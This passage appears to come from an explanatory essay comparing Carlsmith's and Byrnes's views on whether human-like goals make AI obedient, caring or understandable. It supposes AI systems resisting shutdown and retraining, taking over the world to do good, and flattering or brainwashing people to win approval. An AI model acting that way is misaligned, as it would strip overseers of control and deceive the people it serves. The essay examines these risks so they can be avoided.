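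Giving an AI human-like goals is a poor way to make it obedient. As Carlsmith notes, people resist death and brainwashing, so a human-like AI might resist shutdown and retraining. Even an AI with perfect values might take over the world to do good. Carlsmith would prefer an AI that checks whether each action follows its instructions. Such an AI would not try to maximise how often it obeys over its lifetime, so it would let people shut it down even though it could not follow instructions afterwards.

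On this view, the AI's motives could be quite strange, as long as it rejected dangerous options in the situations it actually met. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it can be fooled by specially altered pictures that would not fool a person. He is more hopeful about this for AIs of intermediate ability, and thinks relying on strange motives in machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

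Byrnes is less optimistic about obedience. A brain-like machine that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval may brainwash them. He would prefer a machine that takes pride in working out the truth and telling people even when they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail, but every other plan he can think of seems worse. An AI could also combine conscience with some obedience by refusing to take part in anything it found abhorrent, without resisting people who then retrained it or shut it down. Some conscientious objectors behaved like this when they refused to fight and accepted prison.

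Human-like goals seem better suited to producing care. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people constantly simulate one another to get along, and that fulfilling the preferences they expect others to have often feels good in itself, even with strangers. If so, AIs might come to care about people as they got better at simulating them. But the agents Yoshida and Man trained did not help a partner whose state they could only observe, so understanding someone's needs is probably not enough unless the agent's reward also depends on those needs.

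Human-like goals could also make an AI easier to understand. Byrnes sees this as an advantage, since designers can use their experience of people to think of ways a machine might go wrong. Carlsmith agrees that strange motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. But the resemblance could also mislead people. If a friend apologises for breaking a promise and seems ashamed, people reasonably expect the friend to try harder next time. They might expect the same of a machine that apologised just as convincingly, even if its designers had copied the drive for approval and left out guilt.
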